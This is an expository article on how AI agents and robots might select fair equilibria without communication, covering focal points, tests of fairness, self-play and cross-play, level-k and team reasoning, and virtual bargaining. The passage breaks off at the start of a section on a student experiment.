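# How AI agents might select fair equilibria through implicit bargaining and focal points

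## The problem of choosing among several equilibria

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the problem of which stable outcome players will or should reach when a game has several. For example, two delivery robots may meet at a corridor with room for only one at a time. Both parcels get delivered if one robot yields, but each robot arrives sooner if it goes first. If both enter or both wait, neither gets through. The robots cannot sign a contract and may be unable to exchange messages, so they need another way to settle on the same order. They might rely on a feature of the situation that stands out to both (a focal point), or each might estimate what they would have agreed to if they could negotiate (virtual bargaining). The method they use also determines who waits, so it raises a question of fairness as well as coordination.

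*Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) studies robots that must pass through a corridor one at a time, with no central controller and no messages. Each strategy in the model is a complete passing order, so two robots have two orders to choose from, three have six, and five have 120. Each robot has to infer from the others' positions and velocities which order they are acting on. Driverless cars can face the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video, posted in July 2024, of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other go. Yielding works well among human drivers because they take the gap, but it fails when the other car follows the same cautious policy.

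### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A *game* consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for that player. A robot prefers to go first only in the sense that its payoff is higher when it does. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), Nash called the actions *pure strategies*. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over them, such as entering the corridor with probability 2/3 and waiting with probability 1/3.

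A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. For two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every action a′ of the first player and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every action b′ of the second. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions, and the corridor game has three.

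We can model each robot's action as a choice of passing order. If both choose the same order, the robot that goes first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose different orders, they block each other or both wait, and each gets 0. In each cell below, robot A's payoff comes first.

| | B acts on "A first" | B acts on "B first" |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts on "A first"** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A acts on "B first"** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

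Game theorists call this game the *Battle of the Sexes*, after a 1957 story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a prize fight or a ballet. Some authors call it *Bach or Stravinsky*, which keeps the initials.

Two of the equilibria are in pure strategies. In one, both agents act on "A first", which gives A 2 and B 1. Either would get 0 by switching alone, so neither gains from a change. The same reasoning applies when both act on "B first".

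The third equilibrium is mixed. Suppose B acts on "A first" with probability q. Then A's expected payoff is 2q from acting on "A first" and 1 − q from acting on "B first". A would choose whichever is larger, so it has reason to randomise only when 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3. B therefore picks its own favourite order with probability 2/3, and by symmetry so does A. They match when one insists on its favourite and the other gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Both insist with probability 4/9, and both give way with probability 1/9. Each robot's expected payoff is 2/3.

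The mixed equilibrium is worse for both robots than either pure one, since even a robot that always gives way to a partner that always insists gets 1. The same holds for other payoffs. If each player gets a for their preferred match and b for the other, then in the mixed equilibrium each picks their favourite with probability a/(a + b), they match with probability 2ab/(a + b)², and each expects ab/(a + b), which is less than b. The match rate approaches one half as the two payoffs get closer, but never exceeds it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in games without communication, uses payoffs of 3 and 2, so the mixed equilibrium is worth 1.2 to each player and produces a match 48% of the time.

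### A coin that both players can see

The robots can do better if both see the same fair coin toss and act on "A first" on heads and "B first" on tails. They then always match, and each expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, more than twice what independent randomising gives. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a robot that deviates alone gets 0. This is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The players tie their actions to a common signal, and no player gains by departing from the action it prescribes. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider the fair coin the most reasonable way to coordinate in games like this one, because it maximises the total payoff and gives both players the same expected payoff.

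Robots that meet every day can take turns instead of flipping a coin. Over two days each collects 2 + 1 = 3, so the average is still 1.5 per day. But with a coin, there is a one in eight chance that the same robot goes first in all of four meetings, which can't happen if they alternate.

A coin flip and alternation both require information that the payoff table does not contain. The robots must both see the coin and agree on what heads means. Alternation requires them to agree on who goes first, which is the original problem. The robots' own movements can sometimes provide the missing information. In Alghamdi and Park's simulations, each robot keeps revising its choice to go first or second as it watches the other move. When two robots started with equally strong and opposite leanings, each went first in roughly half of the runs. That is close to what a fair coin would produce, but it depends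 on the robots having time to watch each other before they commit.

### Why equilibrium leaves the choice open

Nash's condition checks whether each player's choice in a proposed pair of strategies is a best reply to what that player expects the other to do. It does not determine where those expectations come from. If robot A expects both to act on "A first" and robot B expects both to act on "B first", each makes a best reply to what it expects, and they deadlock. *GameChat* (2025) starts from the observation that planning for an equilibrium in a symmetric space does not settle who goes first, and it presents a navigation system that lets robots resolve such cases by talking.

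One way to close the gap is a rule that selects a single equilibrium from the payoffs alone, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory of this kind in 1988. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this theory requires the solution not to depend on arbitrary labels. If we swap the names of the two robots in the corridor, and swap the two orders to match, the payoff table stays the same. A rule that ignores names therefore has no basis for preferring "A first" to "B first". Only the mixed equilibrium, out of the three Nash equilibria, is unchanged by the swap, so a rule that treats the players alike and uses only the payoffs must select it, which gives each player 2/3. Both players would prefer either of the other two equilibria, but to reach one they have to use something outside the payoffs,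 such as a name, a coin, a history or a custom.

How much the choice of equilibrium matters depends on the game. Stastny and colleagues distinguish two kinds of game with several *Pareto-optimal* equilibria, meaning equilibria where no alternative outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The players rank these equilibria identically in a *pure coordination problem*, such as when two people only have to say the same word, and differently in a *bargaining problem*. The corridor is a mild bargaining problem, so a method that gets the robots to settle on the same order may still favour one of them every time.

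### Tests of fairness

Saying that agents reached a fair outcome means little without specifying a test of fairness. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that one agent may consider an outcome fair while the other considers it exploitative, even when both know all the payoffs. Five tests cover most of what researchers measure. In a game where two players can agree on (10,1) or (5,5), and each gets 0 without an agreement, a designer who cares only about the total picks (10,1) because it sums to 11 rather than 10.

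| Test | What it compares | (10,1) | (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | The gap between the players | 9, fails | 0, passes |
| Largest minimum | What the worse-off player gets | 1 | 5, preferred |
| Nash product | The product of the players' gains over no agreement | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 5 = 25, preferred |
| Equal expected chances | What each player can expect before the roles are known | Fails with fixed roles; passes if a fair coin assigns the roles, at 5.5 each | Passes, at 5 each |
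| Equal turns | Who gets the better place, round by round | Fails with fixed roles; passes if the players swap every round, averaging 5.5 each | Passes, since neither place is better |

The first three tests agree here, but each has a weakness. Equality is a useful test only among outcomes that waste nothing, because two deadlocked robots also have equal payoffs, 0 and 0. The largest minimum ignores the better-off player's losses, however large, if the worse-off player gains a little. The Nash product depends on what the players would get without an agreement. Suppose the first player had a fallback worth 4. The gains would then be 6 and 1 under (10,1) and 1 and 5 under (5,5), giving products of 6 and 5, so the test would switch to (10,1). Bargaining theory addresses whether a product is the right formula.

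Giving players equal expected chances can conflict with the other criteria. If a coin toss decides who gets 10 and who gets 1, each player's expected payoff is 5.5, which beats a certain 5. A player who looks only at expectations before the toss should prefer the gamble, but after the toss one of them has 1. A fair toss seems fair enough if getting 1 means a few seconds of waiting, but if it means a serious loss and the game happens once, the minimum payoff looks like the better test.

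Under equal turns, timing also matters. In the eight-round records AAAABBBB and ABABABAB, each letter marks the player who got the preferred outcome. Each player got it four times in both records, so any measure that adds up payoffs over the whole period gives both records the same score. In the first record, however, B waits four rounds for a turn. For this reason, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, use as their standard strict rotation, in which each of n players gets exactly one turn in every n rounds, in a fixed order. The same group notes in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that irregular access can mean long and unpredictable waits even when overall shares are similar.

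Stastny and colleagues show that in a symmetric game such as the corridor, every welfare measure that treats the players interchangeably selects the fair coin, so long as the players have one. In asymmetric games, defensible measures can disagree. In their example, one equilibrium has payoffs of (4,1), another has payoffs of (2,2), and a mismatch gives both players 0. Maximising the sum selects the first, 5 against 4, while maximising the minimum selects the second, 2 against 1. Maximising the Nash product selects a fair coin between the two, which has expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either equilibrium alone.

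This produces a failure that Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*. Suppose one company builds an agent to maximise the sum of the payoffs and another builds one to maximise the minimum. Each design follows a respectable idea of fairness, but when the two agents meet in this game, one acts on the first equilibrium and the other on the second, and both get nothing. The tests can still rule out some equilibria. For example, (1,11) has a smaller sum, minimum and product than (15,10), and no impartial measure would rank it higher.

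### Arbitrary conventions and unfair ones

An *arbitrary convention* is a shared way of acting that the group could replace with an equally good alternative. Being arbitrary is different from being unfair, though the two are easy to confuse because people often use "arbitrary" as a complaint.

| Convention | Arbitrary? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives on the right | Yes, the left would serve as well | Yes, by equal payoffs |
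| The first-named player always wins | Yes, "the second-named player" would serve as well | No, by equal payoffs or by equal turns |
| Two players with equal claims split a sum equally | No, the reason is visible in the payoffs | Yes, by equal payoffs |

The remaining combination occurs, for example, when players settle on (10,1) because it has the largest total. Anyone can see that reason from the payoffs, but the outcome fails the test of equal payoffs. The result in the second row also depends on how the players are ordered. If a fair draw decides who is named first each time, the rule gives both players equal chances. If the order is alphabetical by manufacturer, the same firm's robots wait in every corridor.

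Hayler and colleagues suggest checking for arbitrariness by asking whether a different but equivalent signalling convention could replace the one in use, and whether two symmetric players could exchange roles. Acting on "A first" in the corridor is arbitrary by the second test, but that is no reason to avoid it. In one of their test games, two agents cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to lead while the other holds back. The choice of leader is arbitrary, but an agent that refused every arbitrary assignment of roles would never cross. Fairness matters only when leading is worth more than following, or when the same agent always leads.

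### Self-play, cross-play and what the evidence can show

An agent may coordinate perfectly with copies of itself and fail with other agents. *Self-play* pairs an agent with its own copy, and *cross-play* pairs it with an independently made agent. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each self-play training run settles on one side at random, so its robots never crash into each other, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) makes the general point that self-play often yields arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave the name *zero-shot coordination* to the harder goal of succeeding with an independently made partner at the first meeting, with no chance to adapt. The designers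 may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on the conventions it produces. For large language models, the distinction between self-play and cross-play depends on what the model produces. When the model picks each action itself, Hayler and colleagues count two instances of one model as self-play and two different models as cross-play. When it writes a program that covers both players' roles, self-play is the score of that single program, and two independently written programs count as cross-play even if the same model wrote both.

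The way agents are paired limits what a result can establish. A high score in self-play shows that a method can find an equilibrium, but it takes cross-play to show that strangers would find the same one. Even cross-play may leave open who gains. Hu and colleagues, Treutlein and colleagues, and Hayler and colleagues all study games in which the players share a single reward. In Hayler and colleagues' version of the corridor, the pair loses one point every turn until both are through, whoever goes first. Neither agent can come out ahead of the other, so success there is evidence only of coordination. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences over the equilibria are an additional difficulty.

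A score based on joint payoff can hide how players divide the gains, even when their interests differ. Sinishaw and colleagues score two-player games this way, on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 2, a pair of language models scores 1 whether it always reaches the first player's preferred equilibrium or alternates between the two players' preferred equilibria. Judging fairness therefore requires each player's payoff.

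Other kinds of evidence have other limits. A derivation like the one that gave 4/9 shows what follows if players meet its assumptions, but not whether any real player does. Experiments with people show what people do with particular payoffs and labels, often with the help of a language and culture that a machine may not share. Simulated populations can show which conventions spread through many separate meetings and whether one group ends up worse off, but the results depend on which agents the modeller lets meet. Deployed systems show real behaviour, but an observer of two stalled cars can see the deadlock and usually has to guess the payoffs. Without the payoffs, tests that compare them can't be applied.

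## Theory: how focal points select an outcome

Each robot in the corridor game earns more by going first, so the payoffs do not settle the passing order. One order may still stand out to both robots for some other reason. The idea that people coordinate on such *focal points* comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) first appeared in 1960.

Schelling begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. The man cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place that each believes is obvious to both.

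### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. When he asked them to meet someone in New York City with no set place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. When they had to match on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to match on any positive number, two-fifths chose 1. Any answer would have worked if enough people had chosen it. Enough people thought of Grand Central, and Schelling notes that living in New Haven may have helped them do so.

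A good meeting place has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people maps and asked where two parachutists should try to meet. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. If a map has three similar houses, two people who each head for a house meet only a third of the time.

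In those puzzles everyone wants the same thing. Schelling also studied *tacit bargaining*, in which the players' interests differ and they can talk little or not at all.

| Puzzle | Most common choice | How many chose it | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say heads (A gets $3, B gets $2) or both say tails (A gets $2, B gets $3) | Heads | 16 of 22 A's, 15 of 22 B's | A |
| Three players write the letters A, B and C in the same order, for $3, $2 and $1 by position | ABC | 9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's, 14 of 16 C's | A, then B, then C |
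| One sheet has an X and one is blank; if exactly one X remains, its holder gets $3 and the other player $2 | Keep the original X | 18 of 22 holders, 14 of 19 others | The original holder |
| Each claims part of $100, and both get nothing if the claims exceed it | $50 | 36 of 40 | Neither |
| Players with incomes of $100 and $150 share a $25 tax | $10 and $15 | 7 of 10 with the lower income, 5 of 6 with the higher | Depends on the test of fairness |
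| The owner and the finder of $16 write claims after a mediator suggests $11 and $5 | $11 and $5 | All 8 owners, all 7 finders | The owner |

The heads-or-tails puzzle is a Battle of the Sexes. If we pair every A in the sample with every B, they match 58% of the time, and A averages $1.66 while B averages $1.25. If both had chosen at random, they would have averaged $1.25 each. The focal point improved coordination, but practically all of the gain went to A.

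In the puzzle with three letters, by contrast, C has good reason to go along with the order ABC, even though it gives C the smallest prize. If all three players chose orders at random, they would match about once in 36 tries and average less than 6 cents each. With the frequencies in the table, all three write ABC in about 55% of groups, so C averages about 55 cents. The worse a group would do without a biased focal point, the more the focal point helps the player it disfavours. The samples are small and informal, so the averages illustrate the mechanism but measure it only roughly.

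Schelling argues that prominent outcomes attract people even when they can talk. Negotiators settle on round numbers, split the difference, or copy an earlier agreement that has little to do with the present one. A negotiator who retreats from a demand of 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, whereas one who retreats to 49% looks ready to concede more. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives the reasoning for talks with a deadline. At the last moment, the players have no time for another exchange, so they face a tacit game. If both know which agreement would stand out at that point, neither has much reason to accept less beforehand.

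### Precedent and convention

A solution that worked last time is prominent for that reason alone. The philosopher David Lewis used this to explain how social conventions last, in *Convention* (1969). The economist Robert Sugden reconstructs the argument in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, using one of Lewis's own examples. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. One person had to call back while the other waited, and by custom the original caller did. A resident whose call drops remembers that this worked before, expects the other person to remember it too, and so follows the custom again. Each success strengthens the expectation for the next time.

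No two dropped calls are exactly alike, so the residents must also see the same resemblance between this call and earlier ones. They could describe their past behaviour in endless other ways, such as "the original caller calls back until this Tuesday, and then the other person does". Lewis answers that people find the same few analogies natural and ignore the rest. This assumption about human psychology may fail for agents that have a different history or describe it differently.

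Lewis also needed an account of what the residents know about each other. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the concept.

Lewis restricted his theory to situations in which the players' interests mostly coincide. That fits a dropped call, where it hardly matters who calls back, but it leaves out much of what makes a convention unfair. Sugden describes three conventions that drivers have used at crossroads, which give priority to the car that would arrive first, the car on the more important road, or the car coming from the right. Any of the three prevents collisions, and precedent can sustain it. But the rule favouring the main road makes a driver who lives on a side street wait at the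 same junction every morning.

### Best replies and levels of reasoning

Lewis suggested that people might choose a salient option as a last resort, because they expect others to do so, or because they expect others to expect it. Economists now say that an option has *primary salience* if it comes to a player's mind first, without any thought about the partner, and *secondary salience* if the player expects it to have primary salience for the partner. Someone who has to name a number may think of her own birthday, but if she has to match a stranger, she will try to guess what the stranger would think of.

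*Level-k* theory adds further steps of the same kind. A level-0 player picks what has primary salience, or picks at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. *Cognitive hierarchy* theory is similar, except that each player makes the best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels.

We can use level-k theory to work out how strong a label has to be to coordinate the robots in the corridor. Suppose a level-0 robot acts on "A first" with probability s, perhaps because A comes first in the alphabet. At level 1, robot A expects a payoff of 2s from "A first" and 1 − s from "B first", so it acts on "A first" if s is above 1/3. Robot B expects s from "A first" and 2(1 − s) from "B first", so it gives way only if s is above 2/3. Above 2/3, both robots act on "A first" at every level from 1 upwards. If the robots were indifferent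 between the two orders, any s above 1/2 would be enough, so a label has to be stronger when their interests conflict.

When s lies between 1/3 and 2/3, level-1 robots insist on going first, level-2 robots expect this and give way, and level-3 robots insist again. Two robots at the same level make the same choice, so they never coordinate. Level-1 and level-3 robots both go first when they meet a level-2 robot. The advantage goes to the robot that reasons for an odd number of steps, regardless of any claim to the better place.

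In a stricter version of the theory, players use labels only to break ties between equal payoffs, so labels would have no effect in the corridor. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* considers that implication too extreme, given how people behave in experiments.

### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

Best-reply reasoning has trouble even in a game where the players' interests don't conflict. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes two footballers on the same team. One is about to pass, the other is about to run, and they have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Game theorists call this game *Hi-Lo*.

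| | B runs left | B runs right |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A passes right** | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |

Almost everyone thinks the players should go right, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from individual rationality. If A believes that B will go left with probability p, left is worth 10p to A and right is worth 11(1 − p), so left is better whenever p is above 11/21, or about 52%. A therefore needs a reason to expect B to go right, but B will go right only if B expects A to. Knowing that both are rational does not give either player such a reason, because (left, left) is also a Nash equilibrium.

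In Sugden's story, a coach tells two players, A and B, to go right because this maximises the chance of a goal. A objects that going right is a good move only if B also goes right, and that the coach has given B no more reason to do so than A has. This objection is correct, though it sounds perverse, if each player asks only "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?"

Level-k theory predicts the better equilibrium, in which both players go right, if level-0 players choose at random, since right then has an expected payoff of 5.5 and left has 5. But this result depends on the assumption about level 0. If something about the pitch led level-0 players to go left 60% of the time, every higher level would go left too. Level-k theory can therefore predict what players do in Hi-Lo without showing that the better equilibrium is the rational choice.

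In 1975, the philosopher David Gauthier proposed an additional principle that if one equilibrium is at least as good for everyone as every other, and better for someone, each player should do their part in it. Sugden replies that this principle does not follow from individual maximisation, because it is addressed to the players together. Real groups also get stuck on worse equilibria. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) imagines an island where everyone expects aggression. Two aggressive people get 20 each and two friendly people would get 50 each, but a friendly person who meets an aggressive one gets 0. Aggression is focal there, and nobody can improve the outcome by acting alone.

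In *team reasoning*, each player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is (right, right), so both go right. The philosopher David Hodgson noticed the Hi-Lo puzzle in 1967, and Michael Bacharach and Sugden later developed team reasoning into a theory of focal points. It departs from the usual assumption that each agent chooses individually. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) accept that team reasoning might explain much of the data on coordination, and compare it with more conventional explanations.

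In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff, so the game tests only whether they coordinate. In the corridor, a robot that asks "What should we do?" still has to compare (2,1) with (1,2), and any measure that treats the two robots alike ranks these outcomes equally. Team reasoning can support the rule "follow the clue if there is one", because both robots do better with the rule than without it, but it does not make the clue impartial.

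### Why labels matter

Gauthier has an example that connects Hi-Lo with Schelling's puzzles. In 1910, a traveller from Leicester tells a friend that her train reaches London at 12:05. Both then realise that two trains arrive at that time, a Midland Railway train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Meeting is worth 5 to each of them, and they don't care which station they meet at. If they reason only from the payoffs, they can't distinguish between the stations, so the best they can do is choose at random, for an expected payoff of 2.5. But both know that the Midland carries more passengers, so St Pancras stands out.

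Gauthier's solution was to redescribe the options so that each friend chooses between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, rather than between the two railways. If both seek it, they get 5. If either ignores it and picks at random, they get 2.5 on average. The redescribed game is structured like Hi-Lo, with one equilibrium that is best for both, so whatever solves Hi-Lo also solves this game.

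Bacharach generalised the idea in his theory of *variable frames*, where a player's options depend on the descriptions that come to mind. *A Theory of Focal Points* (Sugden, 1995) similarly separates the game from each player's private description of it. A random process generates the labels that a player sees, and each player chooses a rule that picks a label for every description that might come up. The players need rules that work well together, so a rule such as "choose the busier railway" is useless if the partner doesn't know which one is busier.

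Without shared labels, players have no way to coordinate on one of several equally good equilibria. Schelling imagines a game with two equilibria worth 10 to each player, in which someone has scrambled the names and positions of the options separately for each player. "The one on the left" no longer means the same thing to both of them, so each can expect only 5. Lowering one equilibrium to 9 solves the problem, because even this small difference in payoff lets both players identify and choose the one worth 10.

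The focal equilibrium can even have a lower payoff than the others. Suppose there are three equilibria worth 10 and one worth 9, again with scrambled labels. If both players aim for a 10, they match a third of the time and average 3.33, but if both aim for the unique 9, they get 9.

Players who meet repeatedly can create their own labels. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in 1990 that players without common names for their actions can choose at random until they match, and then use "what we did last time" as a shared label. The symmetry argument also underlies *other-play*, a method Hu and colleagues proposed for training agents to coordinate with partners they haven't trained with.

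### Salience as a function

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) defines focal points formally before testing what is salient to language models. Let E be the set of equilibria of a game. A *salience function* S assigns each equilibrium e in E a number S(e) ≥ 0, which measures how strongly e stands out. A focal point is an equilibrium e\* with S(e\*) ≥ S(e) for every e in E.

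If both players have the same salience function and one equilibrium scores highest, that equilibrium is their unique focal point. If several tie for the highest score, a small random disturbance will break the tie, but both players must see the same disturbance, as they would with a public coin flip.

If the players have different salience functions, there may be no common focal point. Suppose "A first" has a salience score of 9 for robot A and 1 for robot B, while "B first" scores 1 for A and 9 for B. If each robot acts on what stands out to it, they block each other. Players can disagree about payoffs without disagreeing about salience. In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, most players in role B chose heads, even though they would have earned more if both players had chosen tails. But if each company's robots treat their own serial numbers as the natural starting point, they will disagree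 about both.

Players with different salience functions can still coordinate if the structure of the options helps them. Suppose two people must match on a whole number from 1 to 5, and neither knows whether the other counts from the top or the bottom. Reversing the order swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, so 3 is the only number without a counterpart. Both people can choose it even if they disagree about whether 1 and 5 stand out more than 2 and 4. Aharon and colleagues show that a unique focal point can emerge when exactly one equilibrium has no counterpart, or when several have none and the players agree on which of them is most salient.

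### When a focal outcome is fair

The same argument explains why equality is so often focal. If we swap the two players who are dividing $100, a split of $80 and $20 becomes $20 and $80, and only the split of $50 each stays the same. Schelling counts 9,999 ways to divide the money to the nearest cent with something for each player, and just one of them is equal. Two players who care nothing about fairness could still settle on that split because it is the only equal one. The focal outcome then passes the test of equal payoffs, although the players may not have chosen it for that reason.

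Ideas of fairness can therefore help people coordinate even when their motives are selfish. Schelling suggests that the moral force of a fair outcome grows when it also focuses attention. Myerson makes the stronger claim that a shared idea of justice can determine what selfish people do, because each expects the others to act on it and loses by acting differently. Ideas of fairness may also be less arbitrary than the choice between heads and tails. Binmore (2008) warns against assuming that culture can turn anything into a convention, and suggests that human fairness norms may share a deep structure, as human languages do. If so, people from different places have some common ground to coordinate on, which an artificial agent would have to acquire in some other way.

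Several fair-looking outcomes can compete to be the focal point. In the tax puzzle, most people chose shares in proportion to income over an equal split of $12.50 each. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split. The incomes had not changed, but they no longer stood out. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that when agreements differ in their total payoffs, the largest total may also stand out. In the earlier choice between (10,1) and (5,5), one player could focus on the total and the other on equality, leaving them in a normative disagreement.

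A more basic difficulty arises when the players can't divide what they want. In the corridor, the robots can use equality as a focal point only if they can see a coin toss or take turns. Any clue that selects "A first" or "B first" favours one of them. As Schelling wrote, "Only a discriminatory clue can point to a concerted choice".

In Myerson's model of property, a focal point can give the whole gain to one side. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99 or defer. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 0. With no shared idea of who owns the asset, each claims it with probability 99% in the symmetric equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 0. Once a shared idea of justice identifies an owner, they avoid fights, and the owner gets 99 while the other person still gets 0. Whether that is fair depends on how the owner acquired the asset, which the payoffs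 don't show.

Many of Schelling's clues reward position or power. In one puzzle, the player whose sheet starts with an X does better than the player whose sheet starts blank, because the X was there first. When only one offer has been made, it becomes focal, so a player gains by speaking first and then cutting off communication. A parachutist who can send messages but not receive them can announce where he is and wait for his partner to come to him. Past agreements carry old advantages forward, and a committee can influence how its members share a cost by calling it "dues" or "taxes". Schelling concludes that the outcomes of his puzzles are rather arbitrary and not particularly fair.

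Players who follow a biased focal point can still be rational. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational bargainers in symmetric positions would divide the gains equally, since neither would concede more than the other would. Schelling answers with an example in which two people both confidently expect a split of $80 and $20, perhaps because they saw it on a blackboard. Each expectation is correct, and the person who gets $20 would end up with nothing if they held out for $50. Symmetry is one of many clues players can use, and experiments are needed to find out how often they follow it.

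Sugden finds a more modest defence of focal points in Schelling's work. On this defence, following them is good for each player given what the others do, and everyone does better if all follow them than if nobody does. The corridor passes this test even if A always goes first, since B still does better than in the mixed equilibrium. But the test is weak, because a fair coin that both robots could see would pass it too. The coin would coordinate the robots as well as the alphabet does, and would give B more, making their expected payoffs equal.

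## Theory: virtual bargaining

An alphabetical rule may coordinate the two robots in the corridor, but it ignores what either would accept. If they could negotiate, B would probably object to always going second. *Virtual bargaining* is a theory of how people settle such matters without a conversation. Each player works out what the players would agree to if they could bargain openly, then does their part in it. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) suggests that people coordinate like this all the time, for example when two people lift a table and each goes to the more convenient end.

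*The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) describes two people who must sit opposite each other at a small square table by the sea. One chair faces the water, the opposite chair faces away, and the two side chairs have a partial view. If each person tries to predict where the other will sit, they reason in a circle, like Schelling's couple in the department store. But both may find it obvious that they would agree on the side chairs if they discussed it, so they can sit there without discussing it. If a full view is worth 10, a partial view 5 and no view 1, they have chosen (5,5) over (10,1).

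### From possible agreements to a choice

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, sketch a formal version of the theory. For two players, it comes to three steps:

1. List the *feasible agreements*. An agreement assigns a strategy to each player, and it is feasible if neither player's most profitable way of breaking it would hurt the other.
2. Score each feasible agreement by its Nash product, using the payoffs without an agreement as the *baseline*.
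3. Play your part in the agreement with the highest score.

Every Nash equilibrium is feasible, since no player can profit by breaking it alone. Some feasible agreements are not equilibria, because a player could profit by breaking them without harming the other.

The score comes from Nash's theory of explicit bargaining, also published in 1950. Nash proved that only the product meets four conditions. The agreement must leave no way to make one player better off without making another worse off, and it must treat players in identical positions identically. It must not change when unchosen options are removed, or when one player's payoffs are measured on a different scale.

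In the earlier choice between (10,1) and (5,5), both outcomes are equilibria, so both are feasible. With a baseline of 0, the products of the players' gains are 10 and 25, so each player does their part in (5,5). Moving to (10,1) would double one player's gain but cut the other's to a fifth, reducing the product to two-fifths of its value. Misyak and Chater chose these payoffs because a rule that maximised the total would select (10,1). They argue that real bargainers would reject (10,1), since both know that the player who stands to get 1 would never agree.

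### The Boobytrap game

Misyak and Chater invented a game in which virtual bargaining and Nash equilibrium lead to different predictions. It adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The third option, the boobytrap, works like cooperation but lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and inflicts a heavy loss on a partner who defects.

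| | Cooperate | Defect | Boobytrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| **Defect** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
| **Boobytrap** | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Setting a boobytrap always yields 1 less than cooperating, so it cannot be part of any equilibrium. Once we remove it, defecting always yields 10 more than cooperating. The only equilibrium is therefore (defect, defect), which gives each player 20.

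Two bargainers could do better by agreeing on (boobytrap, boobytrap), which gives each of them 29. They can't rely on (cooperate, cooperate), because a player who breaks that agreement by defecting gets 40 and leaves the other with 10. Defecting from (boobytrap, boobytrap) would lower a player's payoff by 129. The best way to breach it is to cooperate, which raises the player's payoff by 1 and still leaves the partner with 29. The agreement is therefore feasible, and the product of the players' gains over a baseline of 20 is 9 × 9 = 81, compared with 0 for (defect, defect).

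The players do better still if they set boobytraps only occasionally. Suppose each sets one with probability q and otherwise cooperates. A partner who defects then expects 40(1 − q) − 100q = 40 − 140q, while a partner who cooperates gets 30 for certain. Defecting is worse when 40 − 140q < 30, or q > 1/14 (about 7%). At that rate each player expects about 29.93, almost as much as from full cooperation.

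In standard game theory this threat is not credible, because a player who expects cooperation has no reason to give up some payoff to set a boobytrap. The feasibility test considers only one breach at a time. If both players leave out the boobytrap, they end up at (cooperate, cooperate), where either can gain by defecting. The theory therefore has to assume that players carry out an agreement even when they could gain a little by not doing so. It does not have to assume that they are altruistic, and it still predicts mutual defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Misyak and Chater accept that it does not directly explain why many people cooperate there.

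### How eighteen students played it

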